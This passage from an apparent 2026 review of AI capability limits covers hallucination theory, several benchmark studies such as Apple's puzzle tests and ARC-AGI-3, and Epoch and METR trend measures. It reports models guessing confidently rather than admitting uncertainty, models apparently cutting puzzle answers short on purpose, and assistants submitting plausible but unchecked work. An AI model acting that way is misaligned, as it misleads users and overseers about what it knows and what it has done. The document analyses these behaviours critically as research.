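Here s is the share of mentions that are the only one of their kind, W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), N is the number of mentions, and δ measures how poorly the model's confidence matches the facts. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million mentions, about 8% for a million, and zero for a thousand. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about s, so the bound is nearly exact for large amounts of text. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, without a further assumption, the original version also guaranteed nothing when the training text was large compared with the number of plausible unseen statements.

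The condition on δ limits the result to base models. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because it will usually have made any simple change in the model's confidence that would lower the loss. After post-training, δ may no longer be small. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate, because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point, but adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

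A more general theorem in the paper covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A base model that is bad at telling valid statements from invalid ones will also produce invalid ones, at a rate at least about twice its rate of misjudgement. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials. More facts would not have helped, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly found one D by spelling the word out letter by letter.

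Kalai and colleagues blame tests for the hallucinations that remain after post-training. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On a test that gives no credit, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering.

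The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show what share of false answers the tests cause. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If they are right, developers can reduce false answers considerably without first expanding a model's knowledge.

### How often current models answer falsely

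*AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a test that does penalise guessing. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 48, according to the *All evaluations* page of Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test.

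For models with both a published index and accuracy, subtraction gives the shares of wrong answers and unanswered questions. The last column shows the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, which Artificial Analysis (2025) calls the hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
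| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 (August 2026) | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

The hallucination rate can mislead, and a low rate is not evidence of knowledge. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate in September 2026, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost always declined to answer when it didn't know. Fable 5.1 gave about as many wrong answers as Fable 5, but its rate is higher because it knew more and so had fewer questions left to get wrong.

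Developers clearly have some choice in how often their models guess. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have won the autumn edition by guessing less rather than by answering more questions correctly. Its accuracy was not among the three highest, which were 68%, 67% and 66%. With an index of 54, it can have been wrong on at most about 12% of the questions and must have declined at least about 22%.

The 22% in the table doesn't confirm the 20% in the birthday example, because the testers chose difficult questions, nobody outside the companies knows how often the answers appear in the training text, and the bound doesn't apply to models after post-training. The scores do show that false answers became much less common on this test within a year, though the best models still gave a substantial number of them.

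### A survey that claims fundamental limits

The most ambitious attempt to unite these results comes from Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They argue that scaling can't remove five weaknesses: hallucination, poor use of long prompts, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and a poor fit between text and images. Their main impossibility theorems concern hallucination:

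| Claim | Condition that matters | With outside information or the option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Every model is wrong on infinitely many questions | The truth is built to contradict the models | The model can decline or consult a source |
| No model can always tell whether a program will stop | The model must answer yes or no | The model can decline in the hard cases |
| A finite model can't reproduce every function | The function can be as complex as one likes | A database can store facts outside the model |
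| Learning many unconnected facts takes too many examples | The model must memorise them all | The model can look them up |

The first claim is true, but their printed proof doesn't establish it. The proof assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model is wrong only once. The version by Xu and colleagues works.

The proof about programs is correct. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get a program that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. But Mohsin and colleagues also count a refusal to answer as a failure, because it "reveals incompleteness". That is a reasonable complaint about usefulness, though a refusal isn't a false statement. Many loops that programmers ask about are also easy to analyse, even though no method works for every loop.

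The claim about how many examples a model needs is the weakest. For m facts, an error rate of ε and a failure probability of δ, the theorem requires on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ) examples. This grows only slightly faster than the number of facts, but the paper's later conclusion is that removing hallucination would take "exponential data". The formula also gives a number of examples that is enough, but the proof uses it as the minimum. If the training text states every fact correctly and equally often, a learner only has to see each one once. For a million facts, about 17 million random examples would cover them all with 95% probability. The theorem requires about 100 times as many at an error rate of 10%, if its unstated constant is 1.

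Mohsin and colleagues also argue that false claims in the training text, which they put at 2% to 3% of common web data, set a minimum error rate. That would be true of a model that copied its sources at random, but a model that gives the most common answer will be right if 97 pages out of 100 give the right date.

Their evidence on rare facts is better than their theorems. They report that GPT-4's factual precision was below 40% for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10 views a day, compared with over 90% for very popular subjects. GPT-4 is an old model, but the pattern matches the birthday argument's prediction. They also report that in fast-changing fields more than half of what a model has learned can be out of date within six months. Making a model larger does not by itself fix either problem if the fact is missing from its training text or has changed since.

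Search helps with both, but Kalai and colleagues warn that it is not a complete solution, because a model trained to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing. A version of Fable 5.1 that had the same knowledge but abstained instead of guessing wrongly would leave 32% of the test's questions unanswered. It would also have to recognise which of its answers were wrong. A model that can't do this must either give some wrong answers or withhold some right ones.

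## Experiments designed to expose failures

Researchers have also looked for limits by building tasks they expect chat models to fail. They change a familiar problem so that remembering the answer no longer helps, or they make a problem harder in steps and record where accuracy drops sharply. These experiments have found real failures, but many shrank or disappeared when researchers tested later models or changed the method. In some cases the models had improved, while in others the original test had prevented a model from performing as well as it could.

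### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 grade-school mathematics questions, so models may have been trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, then ran 25 models on them. The strongest included GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

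Twenty-one of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. This suggests that some models had partly memorised the test, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation in scores between versions, which was more than 12 points for one small model, as a sign of fragile reasoning. That evidence is weaker, because if a model gets 80% of such questions right, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points between its best and worst results on 50 versions.

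Adding an irrelevant detail to maths word problems lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% for the worst affected and significantly even for o1-preview. These drops were too large to be due to chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the extra detail.

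Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data. The models may instead have learned a convention of school mathematics, that every number in a question usually matters. Either way, being misled by irrelevant details would affect users, because real requests are full of them. But the study only covers models from 2024.

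### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experiment that raises difficulty in steps also comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
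- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move without running any code, and a simulator checked the moves. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

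On small puzzles, versions of these models without reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both solved almost none. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Their reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left.

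Two further results suggested that the length of the solutions did not fully explain the collapse. The models did no better on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping when they were given the solution method and only had to carry it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

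A sudden collapse does not by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning. As in the earlier example of a 20-token task, one mistake ruins the attempt, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With a fixed error rate, a model's chance of success would be:

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
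| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | almost 0% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) defends this explanation. Its experiment relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models an explicit rule for each move. Accuracy then fell in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

A fixed error rate can't explain all of Apple's results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time, the same error rate would give it about 66% at eight disks, but almost none of its eight-disk solutions were right. Its first mistake also came earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100). So the models made more mistakes per move in larger puzzles, even though each move follows the same simple rule. This is a real weakness, but a more ordinary one than an inability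 to reason.

### Replies and later tests

Critics argued that the test was unfair to the models. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later removed them, but replied that the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

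Lawsen's other main objection was that the models hit limits on the length of their answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. He concedes that this can't explain a collapse at eight disks, so he argues that the models cut their answers short on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

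That test shows that the models could produce a working solution, but not that they could reason their way to one, since programs for Tower of Hanoi are common in training text. Shojaee and colleagues compare the test to allowing software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sided with Apple, but admitted that many people also fail with eight disks and that this is why we invented computers. People deciding what to use a model for usually need to know how well it does when it can write and run programs.

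*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks, and it wrote less per request once the puzzle was too hard. This is good evidence that length was not the only problem.

On River Crossing, however, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. So the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and a collapse on one puzzle does little to predict where a model will fail on another.

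Models can also complete a long Tower of Hanoi solution when the work is organised differently. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each copy of the model handled a single move, and several copies voted on that move until one answer led by a set margin.

Voting works so well because requiring a larger lead makes a wrong choice much less likely. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, the votes are independent, and all the wrong ones pick the same wrong move. If the system accepts a move once it leads by k votes, it chooses the wrong one with a probability of about (1/99)ᵏ. With a lead of three, the system would have a 34% chance of getting through all the moves, and with a lead of four it would have a 99% chance. But the researchers had broken up the task for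 the models, which is much harder to do when a task has no known solution.

Newer models still collapse on harder puzzles when they have to write out a whole solution. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. On Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level. No model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. But GPT-5 Pro solved every level of a logic puzzle up to the sixth, while most of the others began to fail at the third. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube.

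These results show that the point of collapse varies greatly with the model and the puzzle. They don't support the paper's claim that models that truly reason would decline gradually. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula used for the table of disks above, which implies that even a careful solver with a small error rate would decline abruptly.

### The ARC-AGI series

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that has run since 2019. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs it, each version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The puzzles rely on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, so extra knowledge should not help much. Whenever AI has caught up with one version, the foundation has built a harder one, so the series also tests whether a deliberately chosen gap between people and AI will last.

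Versions 1 and 2 test reasoning about a fixed puzzle. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. By July 2026 the best models scored about 98% on version 1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reported that language models scored below 20% on version 2, but newer models have since scored above 20%.

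Version 3 replaces the grids with simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One reason for the change, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is that developers can train models on material aimed at a fixed set of puzzles, which makes high scores less informative.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. People can solve all the games, though not everyone does. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

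When version 3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All three results came from the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. ARC Prize published the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory management |
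|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness added 61.5 points with no reasoning, while going from no reasoning to the maximum in the standard harness added 27.5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement in two months.

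### When the test holds the model back

A model can score below its ability because of how it is tested, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long.

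OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but the foundation's later results for Astra confirm that memory can make a very large difference.

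The gap between Astra's two scores therefore can't come from a lack of basic ability to solve the games, because Astra solved nearly all of them with the same parameters when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The standard score is still meaningful, because the standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, and writing down what it will need later is a useful ability. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The standard harness is also better for comparing companies, while the other harness shows more about what a customer can get from the finished product.

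A better harness also can't make up for everything a model lacks. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed much of the test with OpenAI's settings, and Astra's near-perfect score required both a better model and a better harness. In that set-up, Astra also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer. Still, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

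The reasoning setting can hide a model's ability in the same way. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test with 300 logic puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many at its highest setting as it did without reasoning. No model scored above 27%, so GPT-5.2 must have gone from solving one puzzle to solving 81. At the highest setting, 35% of requests failed for technical reasons before the model returned an answer, and about 42% of the answers it did return were right. Server failures therefore account for part of its low score.

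Some reports of failures are wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, got only 7 of 11 questions about chains of exceptions to rules right. The paper later withdrew the claim because no script could be found that reproduced it and the model got all 11 right in a new run.

### Failures in 2026 models

Current models still fail at tasks that seem easy for people, such as the clock-reading test mentioned earlier. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes another, a guessing game in which one player narrows down a set of items by asking questions. With 16 items, Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in five of its eight games, and the player asking the questions had no way to notice. Five other leading models made no such mistake in 40 games. Eight games are too few to measure the error rate well, but the difference is much too large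 to be chance. With other numbers of items, the other models also lost some games to wrong answers, though less often than Opus 5.

*Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) found a more widespread weakness in a test of AI assistants. GPT-5.5 tended to submit plausible work before checking exact identifiers and firm requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro often scored zero when a task needed an exact count or format, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced polished documents that violated security limits or got the source of information wrong. The hardest tasks were not ordinary reasoning questions. A careful office worker could avoid many of these mistakes by rechecking the work, though that is a judgement about the tasks, not a measured human result.

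Results on harder questions show how soon such findings can go out of date. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 75 of 100 questions at least once in 20 attempts each, but only 52% of all its attempts were right. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 91, though the number of attempts may have differed. In a much smaller test, derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Claude Opus 5 finally escaped from a ten-room text adventure he wrote to test new models.

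### Which claimed limits lasted

The table shows what happened to the main failures when researchers tried later models or other methods.

| Claimed limit | Models that showed it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details ruin simple mathematics | 25 models from 2024 or earlier, including o1-preview | Unsettled: Mirzadeh and colleagues tested nothing newer |
| Tower of Hanoi collapses at about eight disks | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Partly: some later models still collapse when they write out every move, but voting on single moves solved 20 disks |
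| River Crossing fails at three pairs | The same models | No: Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three |
| Models can't solve ARC-AGI-1 grids | Early language models | No: about 98% by July 2026 |
| Models can't learn unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | The best models of March 2026 | No: 62.7% on the standard harness by September, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory management |
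| GPT-5.4 fails on chains of exceptions | GPT-5.4 at low effort | No: the authors withdrew the claim |
| Models can't escape a ten-room text adventure | Earlier models | No: Claude Opus 5 did, according to derekjames |
| Assistants miss exact counts, formats and identifiers | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Too early to tell |
| Models give wrong answers in a guessing game | Claude Opus 5 most often, five other leading models less often | Too early to tell |

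A single failure shows a limit of one model under one way of asking. To show a broader limit, researchers would have to repeat the task on later models, vary the reasoning effort, memory and tools, and find that the failure persists. The proofs in the previous section could in principle rule out success in advance, but only for systems that meet their conditions. The experiments in this section can't, because tests of today's models don't cover methods that nobody has tried yet.

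The table doesn't show what share of all failures will disappear, because researchers are more likely to repeat famous tests and developers are more likely to work on them. A company may also fix a well-known puzzle by training on similar ones, which would leave the same weakness elsewhere. The best check is to write new problems that need the same ability and keep them out of the training data.

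Users have to judge a model in the set-up they have. It matters little to a hospital that a different harness would have prevented a mistake if the hospital doesn't have that harness.

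## Test scores over time

The failures in the previous section come from single models tested once or a few times. To judge whether progress has slowed, researchers compare scores over several years. Many tests no longer register improvement, often because the tests are flawed. Epoch AI and METR have each built a scale meant to avoid this problem, and neither showed a clear slowdown up to November 2026. But both scales rely mainly on tasks that software can grade, and there is little good evidence on whether ordinary chat answers are still improving.

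### Why a curve can flatten while ability rises

The simplest reason for scores to level off is that models already solve nearly every problem on the test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems with answers that software can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Later models may be much better at mathematics, but Tier 4 can't measure the improvement.

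Those two percentages come from different versions of the test. Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Errors in an answer key lower the highest score that correct work can earn. If 10 of 50 official answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician gets 80%, and scores that level off there look like a limit of the models. The corrections probably explain only part of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong and the 2025 model had lost a point on each, its true score would have been below half.

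SWE-bench Verified had the same fault. It contains 500 bug reports and requests from real software projects. A model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed (covered by The Decoder in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might call a function by a name not given in the task. These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every task correctly might score only about 84%.

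The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. Leaked questions first push a score curve up and then flatten it. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 80% of the questions on a test and can solve half of the rest. It scores 90%. If it improves enough to solve 70% of the rest, its score rises only to 94%. On SWE-bench Verified, a score well above 84% would be a reason for suspicion, since the model would have to guess unstated requirements or remember them from training.

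Researchers can sometimes check whether test questions leaked into training data by comparing models' scores on two tests. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Only models released after that date could have trained on its questions. If they had, they should score higher on AIME than their results on an older mathematics test would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did score slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15), and a small leak is still possible.

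Unsolved problems avoid leaked answers and wrong answer keys, because nobody has the answers yet. Epoch AI now keeps a collection of them. Solving one is strong evidence of a model's ability, as with OpenAI's 90 solutions mentioned earlier. But unsolved problems are poorly suited to measuring progress over time, because nobody knows how hard one is until somebody solves it, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program then has to verify the solution.

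### How many tests are full

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They collected 60 text-based tests, mostly from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. For each test they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best and divided it by its expected error. With R for the result, their saturation index is:

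saturation = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 tests scored at least 0.7, which they count as high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The index takes little account of how high the scores are, so this result doesn't mean that scores on 29 tests are near the maximum. On a test with 400 questions, top scores of 92% and 88% give an index of 0.84, while top scores of 32% and 28% give 0.93. A test on which every model fails at least two-thirds of the questions can therefore count as more saturated than one on which the best models get about 90% right. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case "stagnation" and say that it is often hard to tell from saturation. The difference matters to anyone looking for a plateau in ability, because models stuck at 32% might have reached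 a real limit.

The figure of 29 also depends on how the index counts questions. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so that a few huge tests wouldn't dominate. A test with 400 questions therefore counts as having 20. If all 400 counted, the nearly full test in the example would have an index of 0.03 instead of 0.84. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with the full number of questions, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the tests hardly changed. Their ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but their claim that nearly half of all tests are saturated is not.

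The results on how to keep a test useful are mixed. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 tests were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula depends on expected error, which is smaller when a test has more questions. Expert-written tests were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of a similar age.

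### Joining many tests into one scale

Epoch AI's answer to full tests is to combine many of them, so that a hard test takes over when an easier one fills up. Ho and colleagues described the method in 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the model's ability C, the test's difficulty D, and a number a for how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones:

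score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they weren't scored on the same test. If GPT-4 and o1 were scored on one test, and o1 and GPT-6 Astra on another, o1 links the other two. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

The table shows what the formula predicts for two made-up tests, with difficulties of 140 and 165 and a = 0.1.

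| Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 3% |
| 140 | 50% | 8% |
| 150 | 73% | 18% |
| 160 | 88% | 38% |
| 170 | 95% | 62% |
| 180 | 98% | 82% |

Ability rises by ten points in every row, but gains shrink from 23 points to 3 on the easier test and grow on the harder one. Someone who followed only the easier test might report a plateau.

The acceleration that Epoch found in April 2024 raised the best score's growth from about 8 points a year to about 15. The newer rate has held. Epoch's later figure is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The small difference may come from the choice of tests and dates.

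Anthropic's own progress may have sped up more. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This doesn't contradict Epoch's steady rate, because Epoch follows the best model from any company, and one company can accelerate by catching up with the others. METR also counted models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the rate has not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos.

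According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its wider conclusions about the company, so outsiders can't examine it.

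One assumption behind the index is that a single number can describe a model. This matters for judging a plateau because a company could raise its score by improving its models at mathematics and code while they stayed poor at something that few tests cover. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of the standard Epoch expects from its employees.

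The other assumption is the shape of the curve in the formula, which determines which steps count as equal. The current curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as equal to a rise from 88% to 95%. Epoch could stretch or compress the upper part of the scale, change the formula to match, and fit the test scores exactly as well. Stretching it would turn a steady rise into an acceleration, and compressing it would turn the same rise into a slowdown. No such change could turn a rise into a fall, so the index is good evidence that models have kept improving, but it is weaker evidence that they have improved at a constant rate.

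### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR measures a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, a unit that also has meaning outside the tests. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. In one example from Understanding AI, the model has to speed up a program by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes human programmers about eight hours.

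METR times most of the tasks by paying specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these specialists have about five years of experience on average, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours. The specialists know nothing about the project beforehand, so a colleague who had already worked on it would often be faster. METR therefore compares an eight-hour task to a day's work by a new hire or a freelancer. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time a model spends on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

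METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, meaning the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is an average over very different tasks. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

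METR has published several estimates of how long the horizon takes to double:

| Period covered | Doubling time | When METR published it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | March 2025 |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | January 2026 |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days (4.3 months) | January 2026 |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days (2.9 months) | January 2026 |
| Recent models | About 3.6 months | November 2026 |

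The first figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. The next three come from the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. The last comes from Faisal's news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

The change from 2.9 to 3.6 months is weak evidence of a slowdown. METR corrected a mistake in March that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and it changed the set of tasks again in November, either of which could account for the difference. A comparison with the older trend is more informative. In METR's January table, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the best model 13 months later would have had a horizon of about 13 hours. Faisal reports that GPT-6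 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months.

METR has also considered whether the trend is the early part of an S-shaped curve that will flatten later. It rejects that curve as a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. But as with the curves for reasoning training, the early part of an S-shaped curve shows little about where it will flatten, so the past trend can't rule out a later plateau or help predict when one would come.

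### Why horizons above 16 hours were unreliable

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The tasks in the original set ran from one second to 16 hours, and even the larger set had few tasks near or above 16 hours. The larger set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of them and estimated the rest.

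The formula above shows that such tasks provide little information about a model's horizon. Suppose k is 0.6 and each of the 31 longest tasks takes a person 16 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 14 of them on average, and a model with a 24-hour horizon would complete 17. Chance alone would typically move either result by nearly three tasks, about as much as the difference between them. So METR could easily mistake a model for one with twice the horizon.

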